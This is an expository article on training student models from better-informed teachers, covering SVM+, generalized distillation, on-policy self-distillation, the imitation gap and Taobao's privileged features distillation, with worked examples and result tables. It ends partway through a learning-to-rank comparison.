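# Training a student from a better-informed teacher: privileged information, distillation and the imitation gap

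## Teachers that know more than their students

In machine learning, a model called the student can learn by copying the outputs of a teacher, which may be another model, a hand-written program or a person. Usually both work from the same input, but sometimes the teacher receives extra information during training that the student must work without once it is deployed.

Engineers like this arrangement because the teacher's extra information is often easy to get during training. A driving simulator holds the exact position of every car, an archive of old forecasts comes with a record of what happened next, and exercise books have solutions at the back. The risk is that the student may copy decisions that depend on information it can't observe.

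Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, describe a teacher who supplies the correct classification of each training example together with something more, such as an explanation. In ordinary supervised learning a training case is a pair (x, y), an input and the right answer. Vapnik and Izmailov replace the pair with a triplet (x, x\*, y). They call x\* *privileged information* because the learner has it for the training cases and not for the test. (The first method built on the idea, a variant of the support vector machine called SVM+, dates from 2006, according to *Learning Using Privileged Information*.)

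Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information*, give a medical example. The image of a biopsy is x, the oncologist's written report on that image is x\*, and y records whether the tissue is cancerous. One could train a model to predict the report from the image, then classify the tissue from the predicted report. Lopez-Paz and colleagues think this is a poor plan because writing the report is probably harder than deciding whether the tissue is cancerous.

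### Three cases

Suppose a model forecasts on Monday whether it will rain on Saturday, and forecasts again on Thursday with three more days of observations. Engineers can train the Monday forecast toward the Thursday one before Saturday's weather is known. The student and teacher are then the same model on different days. In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) developed a family of methods using a similar example, but compared each day's forecast with the next day's. If a weatherman puts the chance of rain at 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, Sutton's method raises the forecast for days like Monday, whether or not it rains on Saturday. *Temporal-Difference Networks* (2015) describes this as "learning a guess from a guess".

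The Thursday forecaster has *hindsight information* that the Monday one lacks, meaning privileged information that exists only because time has passed. An outcome is also hindsight information, and some methods use it directly. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), which uses no teacher, a language model forecasts an event and, once the event resolves, receives a reward computed from the probability it gave and the outcome y.

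The second case, *Learning by Cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), trains a car to drive in CARLA, an open-source simulator. The teacher network reads a bird's-eye map of a 64-metre square around the car, with separate layers for road, lane boundaries, vehicles, pedestrians and the state of the traffic lights. The student reads the picture from one forward-facing camera. Both also receive the car's speed and a command such as "turn left", and both output a series of points for the car to steer through. Chen and colleagues explain that the teacher can learn to drive without having to interpret camera images, and that the student mostly has to learn to interpret them because it has a competent driver to copy. Their student was the first to complete every task in the original CARLA benchmark.

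In the third case, called on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), a language model learns from a copy of itself that has read the solution. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the student's prompt asks for the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The teacher's prompt contains the same question, a worked solution that ends in 14, and an instruction to solve the problem afresh.

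| | x: what the student reads | x\*: what only the teacher reads | y: the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | observations up to Monday | observations from Tuesday to Thursday | rain or no rain on Saturday |
| Driving | camera image, speed, command | map of the surroundings | the path that a good driver took |
| Mathematics | the problem | a worked solution | the correct result |

The triplet fits some of the cases imperfectly. Training the Monday forecast on the Thursday one doesn't require y, and in the mathematics case x\* includes y as the last line of the solution.

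### Acting on a partial view

A *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, given what the agent has observed. For a car, the actions are steering and braking. For a language model, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the observation is the prompt plus everything written so far. *Partial observability* means the observation leaves out part of the true state. If two states look the same to the student, its policy must therefore assign the same probabilities in both, as *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) notes.

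In one example of the imitation gap, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, and a goal is equally likely to be at the left or right end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student sees only a few cells around itself, so a good strategy for it is to pick a direction, walk until the end comes into view, and turn back if the goal is not there. The teacher never demonstrates this search because it already knows where the goal is.

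A few standard quantities make the difficulty precise. Write p for the teacher's probabilities over the options k, and q for the student's.

*Cross-entropy* is the usual training loss. It is low when the student gives high probability to what the teacher favours:

H(p, q) = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ

The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* (KL) measures how far apart two distributions are, and the result depends on which of them comes first. The *forward KL* weights the disagreement by the teacher's probabilities:

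KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ log (pₖ / qₖ)

It equals the cross-entropy minus the teacher's own entropy, a number that the student cannot change, so minimising one minimises the other. The *reverse KL* weights the disagreement by the student's probabilities:

KL(q‖p) = Σₖ qₖ log (qₖ / pₖ)

If a teacher passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, and its student always passes on the left, the forward KL is infinite because the student gives zero probability to something the teacher does. The reverse KL is only log 2, about 0.69. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) explains that when a student cannot match a distribution with several peaks, minimizing the forward KL makes it average over the peaks, while minimizing the reverse KL makes it concentrate on one. If the student outputs a single steering angle, averaging left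 and right steers it into the obstacle.

*Conditional expectation* is the average of a quantity over all the cases that share an observation. For the teacher's output p(x, x\*) it is

E[p | x] = Σ P(x\* | x) p(x, x\*), summed over the possible x\*

Suppose that after Mondays that look like this one, the Thursday forecast was 90% half the time and 30% the other half. The conditional expectation is then 60%. Weihs and colleagues prove that the imitator that minimizes cross-entropy outputs this average, which they call policy averaging.

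*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The version that matters for a student asks how much x\* reveals about the teacher's action A once x is already known:

I(A; X\* | X) = H(A | X) − H(A | X, X\*)

Here H is entropy, the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the middle of the corridor the quantity is one bit, because the goal is equally likely to be at either end as far as the student can tell, while the teacher knows where it is. When either end comes into view, the quantity drops to zero because the student can work out where the goal is. The student can therefore copy the teacher easily in some states but cannot copy it faithfully in others.

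### Whose mistakes the training covers

*Behaviour cloning* uses supervised learning to train a student to copy an expert's actions. The training data pairs recorded situations with what the expert did in them. The method's known weakness is that errors compound. A wrong action can take the student into a situation the expert never entered and the recordings don't cover, which makes another error more likely.

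*Off-policy* training uses sequences that someone else produced, while *on-policy* training uses the student's own sequences, with the teacher supplying the right action for each situation the student reached. On-policy training therefore needs a teacher that can respond to new situations, so recordings alone are not enough. Chen and colleagues used a map-reading network as the teacher, which can propose a path from any position on the road. They first trained the student to copy the teacher on recorded drives, then let the student drive and had the teacher correct it. The on-policy stage alone gave equally good accuracy but took longer.

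The same problem exists in text. A model trained only to continue correct solutions has not been trained to continue its own flawed ones. *B-OPSD* (2026) and others call this mismatch exposure bias. Zhao and colleagues therefore let the student write the whole response and take the teacher's probabilities at each token. The weather forecaster mostly avoids the problem, since Monday's forecast does not change Tuesday's weather, but it can still occur if the forecaster writes out its reasoning before giving a number, as the model in *Future-as-Label* does.

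On-policy training changes the situations in which the student practises, but not what the student can observe. If the student moves through the corridor by its own choices and the teacher corrects it, the corrections in the middle are still "left" and "right" equally often.

### More capable, or only better informed

A teacher can be ahead of its student because it is a more powerful model or because it has better information, and "distillation" (training a student on a teacher's output probabilities) covers both cases. In the classic version, due to Hinton and colleagues, a large network teaches a small one and both read the same x. Lopez-Paz and colleagues put this and Vapnik's version in one framework, *generalized distillation*. They show that Hinton's teacher comes from a much more flexible class of functions than its student, whereas Vapnik's can be the simpler of the two because its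 input is so much richer. In the driving experiment, Chen and colleagues likewise gave their teacher a smaller network (18 layers) than their student (34 layers).

OPSD removes the difference in ability between teacher and student. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) explains that the "self" in the name refers to teacher and student deriving from one model, whereas ordinary distillation uses models of different sizes. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the method, describe its teacher as "no stronger than the student, only better informed". The practical advantage is that OPSD needs less compute than distillation from a separate teacher, which is often larger than the student and has to run alongside it.

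If a teacher is only more capable than its student, its answer is still a function of x. The student may be too small to compute that function, or may have seen too few examples, but more parameters, data or training can narrow the gap. A better-informed teacher's answer also depends on x\*. If x does not determine x\*, no amount of training will let the student give the teacher's answer in every case.

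Driving offers fairly direct evidence that this matters. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) started from a rule-based expert that brakes for pedestrians the student's cameras cannot see. They hid such road users from the expert and made it drive more cautiously where the student's perception would be unreliable, then trained the same student architecture on the same amount of data as before. On Longest6 v2, a benchmark of long routes, the student's driving score (route completed, marked down for infractions) rose from 22.5 to 34.1, while the expert's own score stayed the same. On Bench2Drive, which has short routes, the student's score rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. These results are evidence against judging a teacher by its own performance, but they do not isolate hidden pedestrians as the cause, because the changes affected both what the expert saw and how it braked.

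The distinction is less clear in mathematics. Nobody could have deduced Thursday's weather observations on Monday, but the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 follows from the problem, so a reasoner with unlimited time would gain nothing from reading it. In terms of mutual information, the answer at the end of a solution therefore adds nothing to x. It still adds a great deal for a model with a limited token budget, and whether the student can recover it depends on how hard the problem is for that model. Robert and Qader class the reference solution as something a student cannot reconstruct in use, which seems right for hard problems but too strong for easy ones.

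### The decisions, in order

Such training requires a series of choices, and their order matters because a poor early choice is hard to repair later. For example, no loss function can give the student a fact it has no way to infer.

1. Fix x, everything the student will have in use. This includes the sensors or the cut-off date, and also the time or number of tokens it may spend.
2. Choose x\*, and estimate how much of it the student could infer from x. Robert and Qader make this the test of whether privileged information helps or harms, though they caution that the evidence comes mostly from recent preprints on small models.
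3. Choose the teacher: a larger model, the same model with more to read, or a program. If it is a copy of the student, decide whether it stays frozen or changes as the student improves.
4. Choose the target and the loss. Lopez-Paz and colleagues use a weight λ between 0 and 1, where 0 means learning from the true labels alone and 1 from the teacher alone. Forward or reverse KL belongs to this step.
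5. Decide who produces the training sequences, the teacher or the student.
6. Decide how far to follow the teacher, and what takes over where the student cannot. Weihs and colleagues switch to reinforcement learning in those states, which requires a reward. Osa and colleagues put the question of whether one exists at the head of their own list of design choices.
7. Plan the comparison before training starts. Robert and Qader ask for a control run in which the teacher receives empty or random information in place of x\*, since a student can improve for reasons that have nothing to do with what its teacher knew.

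## When extra information at training time speeds learning

Extra information can help a student in a limited but useful way, by reducing the number of examples it needs to reach the best rule available to it. Vapnik's framework is about this kind of help. Vapnik and Izmailov start from the common belief that people need far fewer examples than learning machines do, and suggest that people learn faster because they have teachers who explain things.

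In SVM+, the framework's original method, the student uses the teacher's information to estimate which training cases are hard, rather than copying the teacher's answers as it would in generalized distillation.

### Slack in a support vector machine

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes, labelled +1 and −1, with a flat boundary. It computes a score w·x + b, where the weights w and the offset b come from training, and predicts the class from the sign of the score. If some boundary separates the training cases perfectly, training picks the one with the widest empty strip around it, called the margin. The margin's width is 2/‖w‖, so a small w means a wide margin:

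minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training case i

In most real problems the classes overlap and no boundary manages this. The SVM then gives each training case a *slack* ξᵢ, the amount by which the case may miss the margin, and charges for it at a price C:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

A case with zero slack is on the correct side and outside the margin. If the slack is between 0 and 1, the case is on the correct side but inside the margin. If the slack is above 1, the case is on the wrong side.

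Learning theory gives different guarantees for separable and overlapping classes. Let n be the number of training cases and h the *VC dimension* of the possible rules, which is the size of the largest set of points they can label in every possible combination. When the classes are separable, the bound on the error rate shrinks in proportion to h/n. When they overlap, the error rate can exceed the training error by an amount that shrinks only as √(h/n). Lopez-Paz and colleagues point out that 1,000 examples at the fast rate could match 1,000,000 at the slow one, since 1/1,000 equals 1/√1,000,000. Vapnik and Izmailov make the same comparison with 320 and 100,000 examples. Both comparisons leave out constants and concern worst-case guarantees, so they do not predict results on a particular dataset.

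Vapnik and Izmailov guess that the gap comes from the number of unknowns. An SVM estimates only the weights when the classes are separable, but when they overlap it also estimates one slack variable per training case, so it always has more unknowns than cases.

They test the guess with a thought experiment in which an oracle tells the student how much slack each training case would have under the best rule in the set. The student then only has to estimate the weights, and its error approaches that of the best rule at the fast rate, even though the classes still overlap. Suppose the task is to predict the outcome of surgery from what doctors know beforehand, and one patient with excellent prospects did badly. An ordinary SVM cannot determine whether that patient's result reflects a pattern or bad luck, but the oracle provides this information through the slack value.

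### How SVM+ estimates the slacks

No real teacher knows the slack values. A teacher can, however, supply information x\* from which a program can estimate them, such as a record of complications during the surgery. SVM+ replaces the separate slacks with a *correcting function* φ(x\*) = w\*·x\* + b\*, and learns it together with the decision rule. Pechyony and Vapnik (2010), in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, write the problem as

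minimise ½‖w‖² + (γ/2)‖w\*‖² + C Σ φ(x\*ᵢ)

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − φ(x\*ᵢ) and φ(x\*ᵢ) ≥ 0

The term ½‖w‖² favours a wide margin, as before, and C Σ φ(x\*ᵢ) penalises the total slack. The new term, (γ/2)‖w\*‖², keeps the correcting function simple, so that it cannot produce an unrelated slack for every case. The constraints connect the two functions by letting the decision rule miss the margin on case i by at most φ(x\*ᵢ). They also prevent any slack from being negative.

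After training, w\* and b\* are no longer needed. The classifier labels a new case by the sign of w·x + b, so it needs only x, although the x\* values used in training influenced w and b.

Gavrilov's slides *SVM+* (2012), on Vapnik and Vashist's 2009 paper *A new learning paradigm*, describe an experiment in telling handwritten 5s from 8s in images of 10 by 10 pixels. An independent expert wrote poetic descriptions of the training images, and the researchers turned them into 21 scores for qualities such as stability and aggressiveness. A linear correcting function on those scores has only 22 unknowns however many images there are, whereas an ordinary SVM has one slack variable for each image. Other experiments in the series used the three-dimensional structure of proteins to help classify them by amino-acid sequence, and the later values of a time series to help predict it. Pechyony and Vapnik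 report a clear advantage for the framework in these domains, but that claim needs the kind of control run that Robert and Qader ask for.

The student can also learn without relying on the teacher. If γ is close to zero and the correcting function is flexible, each case in effect gets its own slack, and SVM+ becomes an ordinary SVM. Vapnik and Izmailov's 2015 version adds another safeguard, an individual slack for each case, penalized at 1 + Δ times the usual rate. With Δ = 0 the result is an ordinary SVM, and with an infinite Δ the student depends on the correcting function alone. But SVM+ has more settings to tune, four by Gavrilov's count against two in an ordinary SVM, which is awkward for a method meant for small training sets.

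Vapnik and Izmailov call this mechanism *similarity control*. The name comes from an equivalent form of the problem, the dual, in which training means choosing an influence αᵢ for each training case. The score of a new input is then

f(x) = Σ yᵢ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

where K measures how similar two inputs are. An ordinary SVM chooses the αᵢ from the labels and from the similarity K(xᵢ, xⱼ) of every pair of training inputs. SVM+ subtracts one more term from the quantity that it maximises:

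(1/2γ) Σ (αᵢ + βᵢ − C)(αⱼ + βⱼ − C) K\*(x\*ᵢ, x\*ⱼ), summed over all pairs i, j

Here K\* measures how similar two of the teacher's descriptions are, and βᵢ is the multiplier for the constraint that slack may not be negative. Two images can have nearly identical pixels but very different descriptions, and SVM+ uses both comparisons.

### A biopsy, worked through

In the biopsy example, suppose a hospital has a few hundred images with oncologists' reports, and let y = +1 mean cancer. Surgeons need an answer during the operation, before a report is ready, so the classifier has to work from the image alone.

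Someone first has to turn the reports into numbers, for instance a score for how certain the writer was. Vapnik and Izmailov imagine an uncertain report that mentions "small clusters of abnormal cells of unclear origin". Suppose training produces a slack of 0 for confident reports and 1.5 for uncertain ones, and consider two images of cancerous tissue:

- If the report is confident, the constraint is w·x + b ≥ 1. The rule has to place the image on the cancer side, clear of the margin.
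- If the report is uncertain, the constraint is w·x + b ≥ −0.5. The rule may leave the image slightly on the wrong side.

The student therefore does not have to fit its decision boundary to an image that the oncologist could barely classify. The report is useful if it predicts how badly the best pixel-based rule would do on that image. A report that only states "cancer" would not help with this, because the label y already records the diagnosis.

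However, the cases that are hard for the oncologist may not be the ones that are hard for the student. An oncologist may be certain about a case because of a detail that no rule in the student's set can detect from the pixels. The correcting function then tends to give too little slack to a case that even the best available rule gets wrong, and the student distorts its boundary to try to fit it.

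### What the fast rate requires

Pechyony and Vapnik assume that this mismatch does not occur. They study privileged empirical risk minimisation (privileged ERM), a simplified relative of SVM+. Ordinary ERM chooses the rule with the lowest loss on the training data. Privileged ERM chooses a decision rule and a correcting function together, minimising the correcting function's loss plus a penalty wherever the decision rule's loss is higher.

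The main assumption is that some available correcting function has exactly the same loss as the best decision rule on every case that can occur. If this holds, and the decision rule and correcting function can be learned together at a rate of 1/n, then the decision rule's error also approaches the best rule's error at 1/n, even where learning from x alone converges only at 1/√n. Without the assumption, the bound still converges at 1/n, but to a different and possibly higher error.

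A constructed problem with four possible inputs shows that the gain can be real. The best rule errs on a fraction 1/4 − 2ε of cases, and a quite different rule errs on 1/4 + ε. With ε = 0.001 these error rates are 24.8% and 25.1%, so telling the rules apart takes a lot of labelled data. The fast-rate guarantee for ordinary learning begins only at about 55,000 cases. The teacher in the example chooses x\* so that every correcting function compatible with the inferior rule has an error of at least 1/2, which makes that rule easy to reject. A teacher would have to know a lot about the rules available to the student to arrange this on purpose.

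In practice the student also has to learn the correcting function from the same n cases. Let h\* be the VC dimension of the set of correcting functions. In Vapnik and Izmailov's analysis, the student's bound contains a term of order (h + h\*)/n plus the error made in learning the correcting function, which in standard situations is of order √(h\*/n). Some rough arithmetic, without constants and logarithms, shows why h\* matters so much. Take h = 1,000 and n = 100,000:

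| | Size of the error terms |
|---|---|
| No extra information | √(1,000/100,000) = 0.10 |
| Simple correcting function, h\* = 10 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| Correcting function as complex as the decision rule, h\* = 1,000 | 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12 |

The simple correcting function cuts the terms to a fifth, while the complex one makes them worse than they would be with no teacher. Even with the simple one, part of the bound shrinks at the slow rate, and the benefit comes from h\* being small. The comparison of 1,000 examples with 1,000,000 therefore describes the ideal case. Vapnik and Izmailov hope that a skilled teacher can choose an x\* that makes the correcting function faster to learn than usual, but they call this a guess. Pechyony and Vapnik leave open when SVM+ itself, rather than privileged ERM, is provably better than an SVM.

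None of these results shows a student outperforming the best rule that uses only x. An ordinary student would reach the same rule with unlimited data, so in this theory the extra information helps only when data are scarce.

### One weight per training case

Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2014), in *Learning Using Privileged Information: SVM+ and Weighted SVM*, found a simpler way to describe what x\* contributes. A weighted SVM multiplies each training case's slack by its own weight cᵢ instead of the common constant C. They proved that any SVM+ solution is also a solution of a weighted SVM with weights cᵢ = αᵢ + βᵢ, taken from the dual problem. The whole effect of the oncologist's reports on the classifier can therefore be expressed as one number per image, however long the reports are.

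However, SVM+ can reach only some of the weighted solutions. In every SVM+ solution, the weighted average loss is at least as large as the plain average, so hard cases never count for less overall than they would with equal weights. This is surprising, since Lopez-Paz and colleagues describe a good teacher as one who instructs the student to fail on difficult examples. In the extreme case where all the reports were identical, the correcting function would give every image the same slack. That slack would have to be large enough for the hardest image, which would therefore have an outsized influence on the boundary.

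Lapin and colleagues give an example with three training points on a line, at positions 1, 2 and 3, labelled +1, −1 and +1. With weights of 4, 6 and 2, a weighted SVM classifies the points at 1 and 2 correctly and misclassifies the point at 3, with a loss of 4. The weighted average loss is 8/12, about 0.67, and the plain average is 4/3, about 1.33. SVM+ cannot find this boundary with any choice of x\*. An engineer who knows that the label at position 3 is probably wrong would do better to lower that point's weight directly.

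A weighted SVM needs a source for its weights, however, and Lapin and colleagues consider SVM+ a reasonable choice when privileged features are available. They note that a weighted SVM can outperform SVM+ if it learns its weights from a large validation set. But a team with that much labelled data has less need of a teacher.

### When the extra information is too rich

Pechyony and Vapnik's 2010 theory took the VC dimension of the combined learning problem to be the sum of the dimensions for the decision rule, h, and the correcting function, h\*. Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, showed that this is wrong by constructing a case in which each has dimension d and the combination has 3d. Their corrected upper limit is about 13.8(h + h\* + 1). For the yes-or-no losses they study, the combined dimension is still at most proportional to the sum, so the correction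 affects the constants more than the 1/n rate.

Sharoni and Sabato's other result is more serious for anyone hoping to use detailed privileged information. They analyse a version in which the correcting function marks training cases to ignore, for example because x\* shows that a crowd-sourced label is unreliable. Training minimises the number of ignored cases plus the number of errors on the rest. An ordinary student's training error can never exceed that total, because getting every ignored case wrong would only make the two equal. Privileged ERM can therefore have a better guarantee only if limited data hurts it less, and they prove that this requires h\* to be no more than about 2.25 times h.

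This is a problem for some of the most natural uses of the method. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier that will work from low-resolution images in the field is trained with high-resolution scans of the same subjects, which serve as x\*. The correcting function for such scans usually has to be more complex than the limit permits, unless someone first reduces the scans to a few features.

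The result compares worst-case guarantees and assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the error count, so it does not prove that detailed information fails in practice. SVM+ and most other practical methods minimise a smoother substitute for the error count, and outliers can distort this substitute. Sharoni and Sabato suggest that x\* might still help these methods by identifying the outliers.

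### A test to run first

Four questions can show whether a proposed x\* could help in this way, and an engineer can answer them all before building a teacher.

1. Is the student short of data? Train it on x alone with half the cases and then with all of them. If the error barely changes, there is little left to speed up.
2. Does the best rule the student can find still make mistakes on the training cases? If it separates the classes cleanly, the fast rate already applies.
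3. Does x\* predict which cases the student finds hard? Train the student on part of the data, record its losses on the rest, and try to predict those losses from x\*. If the predictions are no better than a constant, SVM+ has nothing to work with, although the teacher's answers may still be worth copying.
4. Is the function that predicts the losses much simpler than the decision rule? If not, condense x\* into fewer features and repeat the third check.

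Vapnik and Izmailov suggest using later exchange rates as privileged information for predicting whether a currency will rise or fall. The full record of later rates would probably fail the fourth question. But a single number, the size of the largest move in the following week, might identify cases where unexpected news overwhelmed any pattern in the earlier rates. Historical data would be enough to check this.

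## Training the student on the teacher's soft predictions

SVM+ condenses the teacher's information about a training case into one slack value. Generalized distillation instead trains the student on the teacher's predicted probabilities. For two biopsies that both turned out to be cancer, a teacher given the reports might put the chance of cancer at 99% for one and 60% for the other. The student can learn from these probabilities that the second case was less clear, which it couldn't learn from the identical labels.

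### The procedure

Lopez-Paz and colleagues describe three steps:

1. Train the teacher to predict y from x\*.
2. Run the teacher on every training case and turn its scores f(x\*) into a *soft label*, s = softmax(f(x\*)/T). The softmax function exponentiates the scores and rescales them so that they add up to 1.
3. Train the student to predict y from x by minimising the average of this loss over the training cases:

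(1 − λ) H(y, q) + λ H(s, q)

Here H is the cross-entropy, q is the student's output, and y gives probability 1 to the right class. Because cross-entropy is linear in its first argument, the loss equals H((1 − λ)y + λs, q), so the student trains on one blended label. With λ = 0.5, if the teacher gives a cancer case a 60% probability of being cancer, the student's label for it is 80%.

The *temperature* T controls how far the teacher's probabilities spread out. Suppose the teacher's scores for an image of a handwritten 5 are 6 for "5", 3 for "8" and 0 for "1". At T = 1 the probabilities are 95%, 5% and 0.2%. At T = 3 they are 67%, 24% and 9%, which makes it easier for the student to learn that this 5 looks more like an 8 than a 1. The formula divides the teacher's scores by T but not the student's, so a student that matches the teacher perfectly at T = 3 will give "5" a probability of 67%,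 while the teacher gives it 95% at T = 1. The ranking of the classes stays the same, but anyone who needs the student's probabilities, for example to make a forecast, has to correct for this difference.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues treat the *imitation weight* λ as a safeguard, since lowering it returns the student to ordinary learning if the teacher is unhelpful.

The procedure is Hinton's distillation when x\* = x and the teacher is more flexible than the student. It fits the setting of Vapnik's framework when x\* is privileged and the teacher is simpler than the student, although no choice of T and λ makes its loss the same as the SVM+ loss.

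### Knowledge transfer

Vapnik and Izmailov had proposed a method closer to distillation than SVM+ is, which they called *knowledge transfer*. As Lopez-Paz and colleagues summarise it, the teacher first learns to classify x\* by its similarity to m prototypes u₁, ..., uₘ:

f(x\*) = Σⱼ α\*ⱼ K\*(uⱼ, x\*)

The student learns m functions gⱼ(x), each estimating one of these similarities from x. It then fits new weights αⱼ to the true labels and predicts with Σⱼ αⱼ gⱼ(x).

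In the biopsy example, the prototypes might be a handful of typical reports, and the student would estimate from the image how closely the corresponding report would resemble each one. This is easier than predicting the whole report, but the student still has m quantities to learn, and the image may not contain enough information to estimate all of them. Distillation only requires the student to learn the teacher's conclusion. It also works with any type of model, whereas knowledge transfer needs a teacher built from prototypes.

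### Which steps of the rate argument are assumptions

Lopez-Paz and colleagues argue that distillation can speed up learning from the slow 1/√n rate toward the fast 1/n rate. Write C for the capacity of a set of functions (how flexible it is) and ε for the error that remains even with unlimited data. The argument starts from three inequalities:

- A student that learns from labels alone has an excess error of at most O(C_student/√n) + ε_student.
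- The teacher has an excess error of at most O(C_teacher/n) + ε_teacher.
- A student that learns from the teacher does worse than the teacher by at most O(C_student/n^α) + ε_copy, where α lies between ½ and 1.

Adding the teacher's error to the cost of copying it gives a bound for the distilled student:

O((C_student + C_teacher)/n^α) + ε_copy + ε_teacher

By these bounds, the teacher helps if this total is smaller than the bound for a student without a teacher. This requires the teacher to be simple and accurate, and α to be above ½.

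The paper assumes all three inequalities, including the teacher's fast rate, and proves only the addition. The authors believe α is generally above ½ because a soft label carries more information than a hard one. Lopez-Paz repeats the argument in his doctoral thesis, *From Dependence to Causation* (2016), in a chapter he calls "a collection of conjectures".

The term ε_copy deserves more attention than the paper gives it. If the teacher's answers depend on facts that cannot be inferred from x, ε_copy stays large however many training cases there are. With enough data, the bound for the distilled student can then be worse than the bound for a student trained without a teacher.

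Wang (2019), in *Everything old is new again*, notes that the conditions for faster learning were unclear, and proves a faster-learning result for linear predictors with smooth losses. Penalizing the student for disagreeing with the teacher confines the search to predictors near the teacher's. In the error bound, this replaces B², the limit on the squared size of the student's weights, with S², the average squared difference between the teacher's predictions and those of the best possible student. The student learns faster if S² is much smaller than B², so the proof covers teachers whose predictions the best student could nearly reproduce from x.

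### Four synthetic experiments

Lopez-Paz and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 50 features, using 200 cases for training and 10,000 for testing, and repeated each experiment 100 times. Teacher and student were both logistic regressions, and λ = T = 1, so the student was trained without the true labels. The table gives test accuracy for a student without a teacher, a distilled student, and a model given x\* in both training and testing.

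| What x\* contains | No teacher | Distilled | Reads x\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels: the case's exact position relative to the true boundary, where noise corrupts y | 88% | 95% | 96% |
| Clean features: the features without the noise that corrupts x | 68% | 70% | 90% |
| Relevant features: the three features that determine y, the same three in every case | 89% | 97% | 98% |
| Relevant features per example: three features that determine y, different in each case | 55% | 56% | 96% |

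(The paper prints the last distilled figure as "0.56", evidently a slip for 56%.)

Distillation works both with clean labels and when the same features are relevant for every case, because in both experiments x\* is a simple function of x. The teacher has only one or three inputs, so 200 cases are enough to train it. Its score is a weighted sum of features the student also has, so the student can match it exactly. Unlike a hard label, a soft label shows how far a case is from the boundary as well as which side it is on, and 200 such measurements are enough to determine the student's 50 weights.

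When the teacher sees clean features, the student still cannot remove the noise from its own inputs. A calculation not in the paper shows that, because the noise is as strong as the signal, even the ideal rule based on x would be right only 75% of the time. So 15 of the 20 points between the distilled student's 70% accuracy and the teacher's 90% are out of reach for any student. The teacher also did little to close the remaining gap to 75%. It improved the student's accuracy by two points, which the authors do not consider statistically significant.

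When the three relevant features change from case to case, x contains their values but doesn't show which three matter. By a similar calculation, a linear student can reach at most about 58%. Lopez-Paz and colleagues attribute the poor result to the student being linear, but a more flexible student would have much the same trouble, because the features are chosen at random, independently of x.

They also tried real images. With 300 or 500 handwritten digits, a student given 7-by-7-pixel versions improved when its teacher had been given the 28-by-28 originals, and the benefit shrank as the number of images grew. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the teacher was given clean images and the student noisy ones. Distillation on 300 labelled images did not help, but the student improved significantly when the teacher also supplied soft labels for the rest of the 50,000 training images.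 This does not show that the clean images made the difference, since a teacher given the noisy images could also have labelled the rest.

### Letting the teacher read both inputs

Online shops collect a lot of privileged information. In *Privileged Features Distillation at Taobao Recommendations*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) wanted to predict whether a shopper who clicks on an item will buy it. The logs record how long the shopper stayed on the item's page after clicking and whether they read the comments or wrote to the seller. This information is privileged because the shop has to rank its items before anyone clicks.

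In *privileged features distillation* (PFD), Xu and colleagues change the procedure only by giving the teacher x as well as x\*. They explain the reason with expensive items, which shoppers look at for a long time but rarely buy. A teacher given only the time spent on the page will overestimate how often these items sell.

As an invented example of how the student picks up the mistake, suppose that 6% of long visits and 1% of short visits end in a purchase. Expensive items get long visits 80% of the time, but only 1% of their visitors buy. The student sees the price but not the length of the visit, so it learns the teacher's average answer for expensive items, 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 1% = 5%, which is five times the true rate. A teacher that also sees the price might answer 1.2% for long visits to expensive items and 0.2% for short ones, which average to the correct 1%. In general, averaging E[y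 | x, x\*] over the cases that share an x gives E[y | x], the best prediction the student could make. Averaging E[y | x\*] over the same cases is only guaranteed to give this if x adds nothing to what x\* reveals about y.

The results at Taobao fit this explanation. The scores are AUCs, the probability that a model ranks a random purchase above a random non-purchase. On 30 days of data, a student without a teacher scored 0.9040. A teacher that read only x\* scored 0.9651, but its student scored only 0.8965. With a teacher that read both inputs, the student scored 0.9084. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the score of the x\*-only teacher's student from 0.9024 to 0.8613, while the score of PFD's student hardly changed. In a live test, PFD raised the shop's conversion metric by 2.3%.

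Information can also be privileged because using it would take too long. At an earlier stage, Taobao has to score about 100,000 candidate items within milliseconds, which rules out features that depend on both the shopper and the item, such as the shopper's recent clicks in that item's category. Xu and colleagues gave the teacher these features and a more complex network. Clicks rose by 5.0% in a live test, but the test did not separate the effects of the two changes. In offline data, either change alone produced most of the combined improvement.

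Training the teacher first and the student afterwards roughly doubled the training time, so PFD trains both together and lets them share components. The student trains without the teacher's predictions for the first million steps, while those predictions are still poor. The teacher is never trained to match the student, because that would make it less accurate. For purchase prediction, PFD took only 3.6% longer than training without a teacher.

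### Why the best teacher may not have the best student

Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Understanding Privileged Features Distillation in Learning-to-Rank*, compared the options on three public search-ranking datasets. They designated the features most correlated with the label as privileged. The scores below are NDCG@8, which measures how well the top eight places match the ideal ranking and has a maximum of 1.

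| Teacher | Yahoo | Istella | Web30k |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.517 | 0.402 | 0.241 |
| Reads x only | 0.522 | 0.402 | 0.241 |
| Reads x\* only | 0.557 | 0.380 | 0.205 |
| Reads both | 0.566 | 0.417 | 0.252 |

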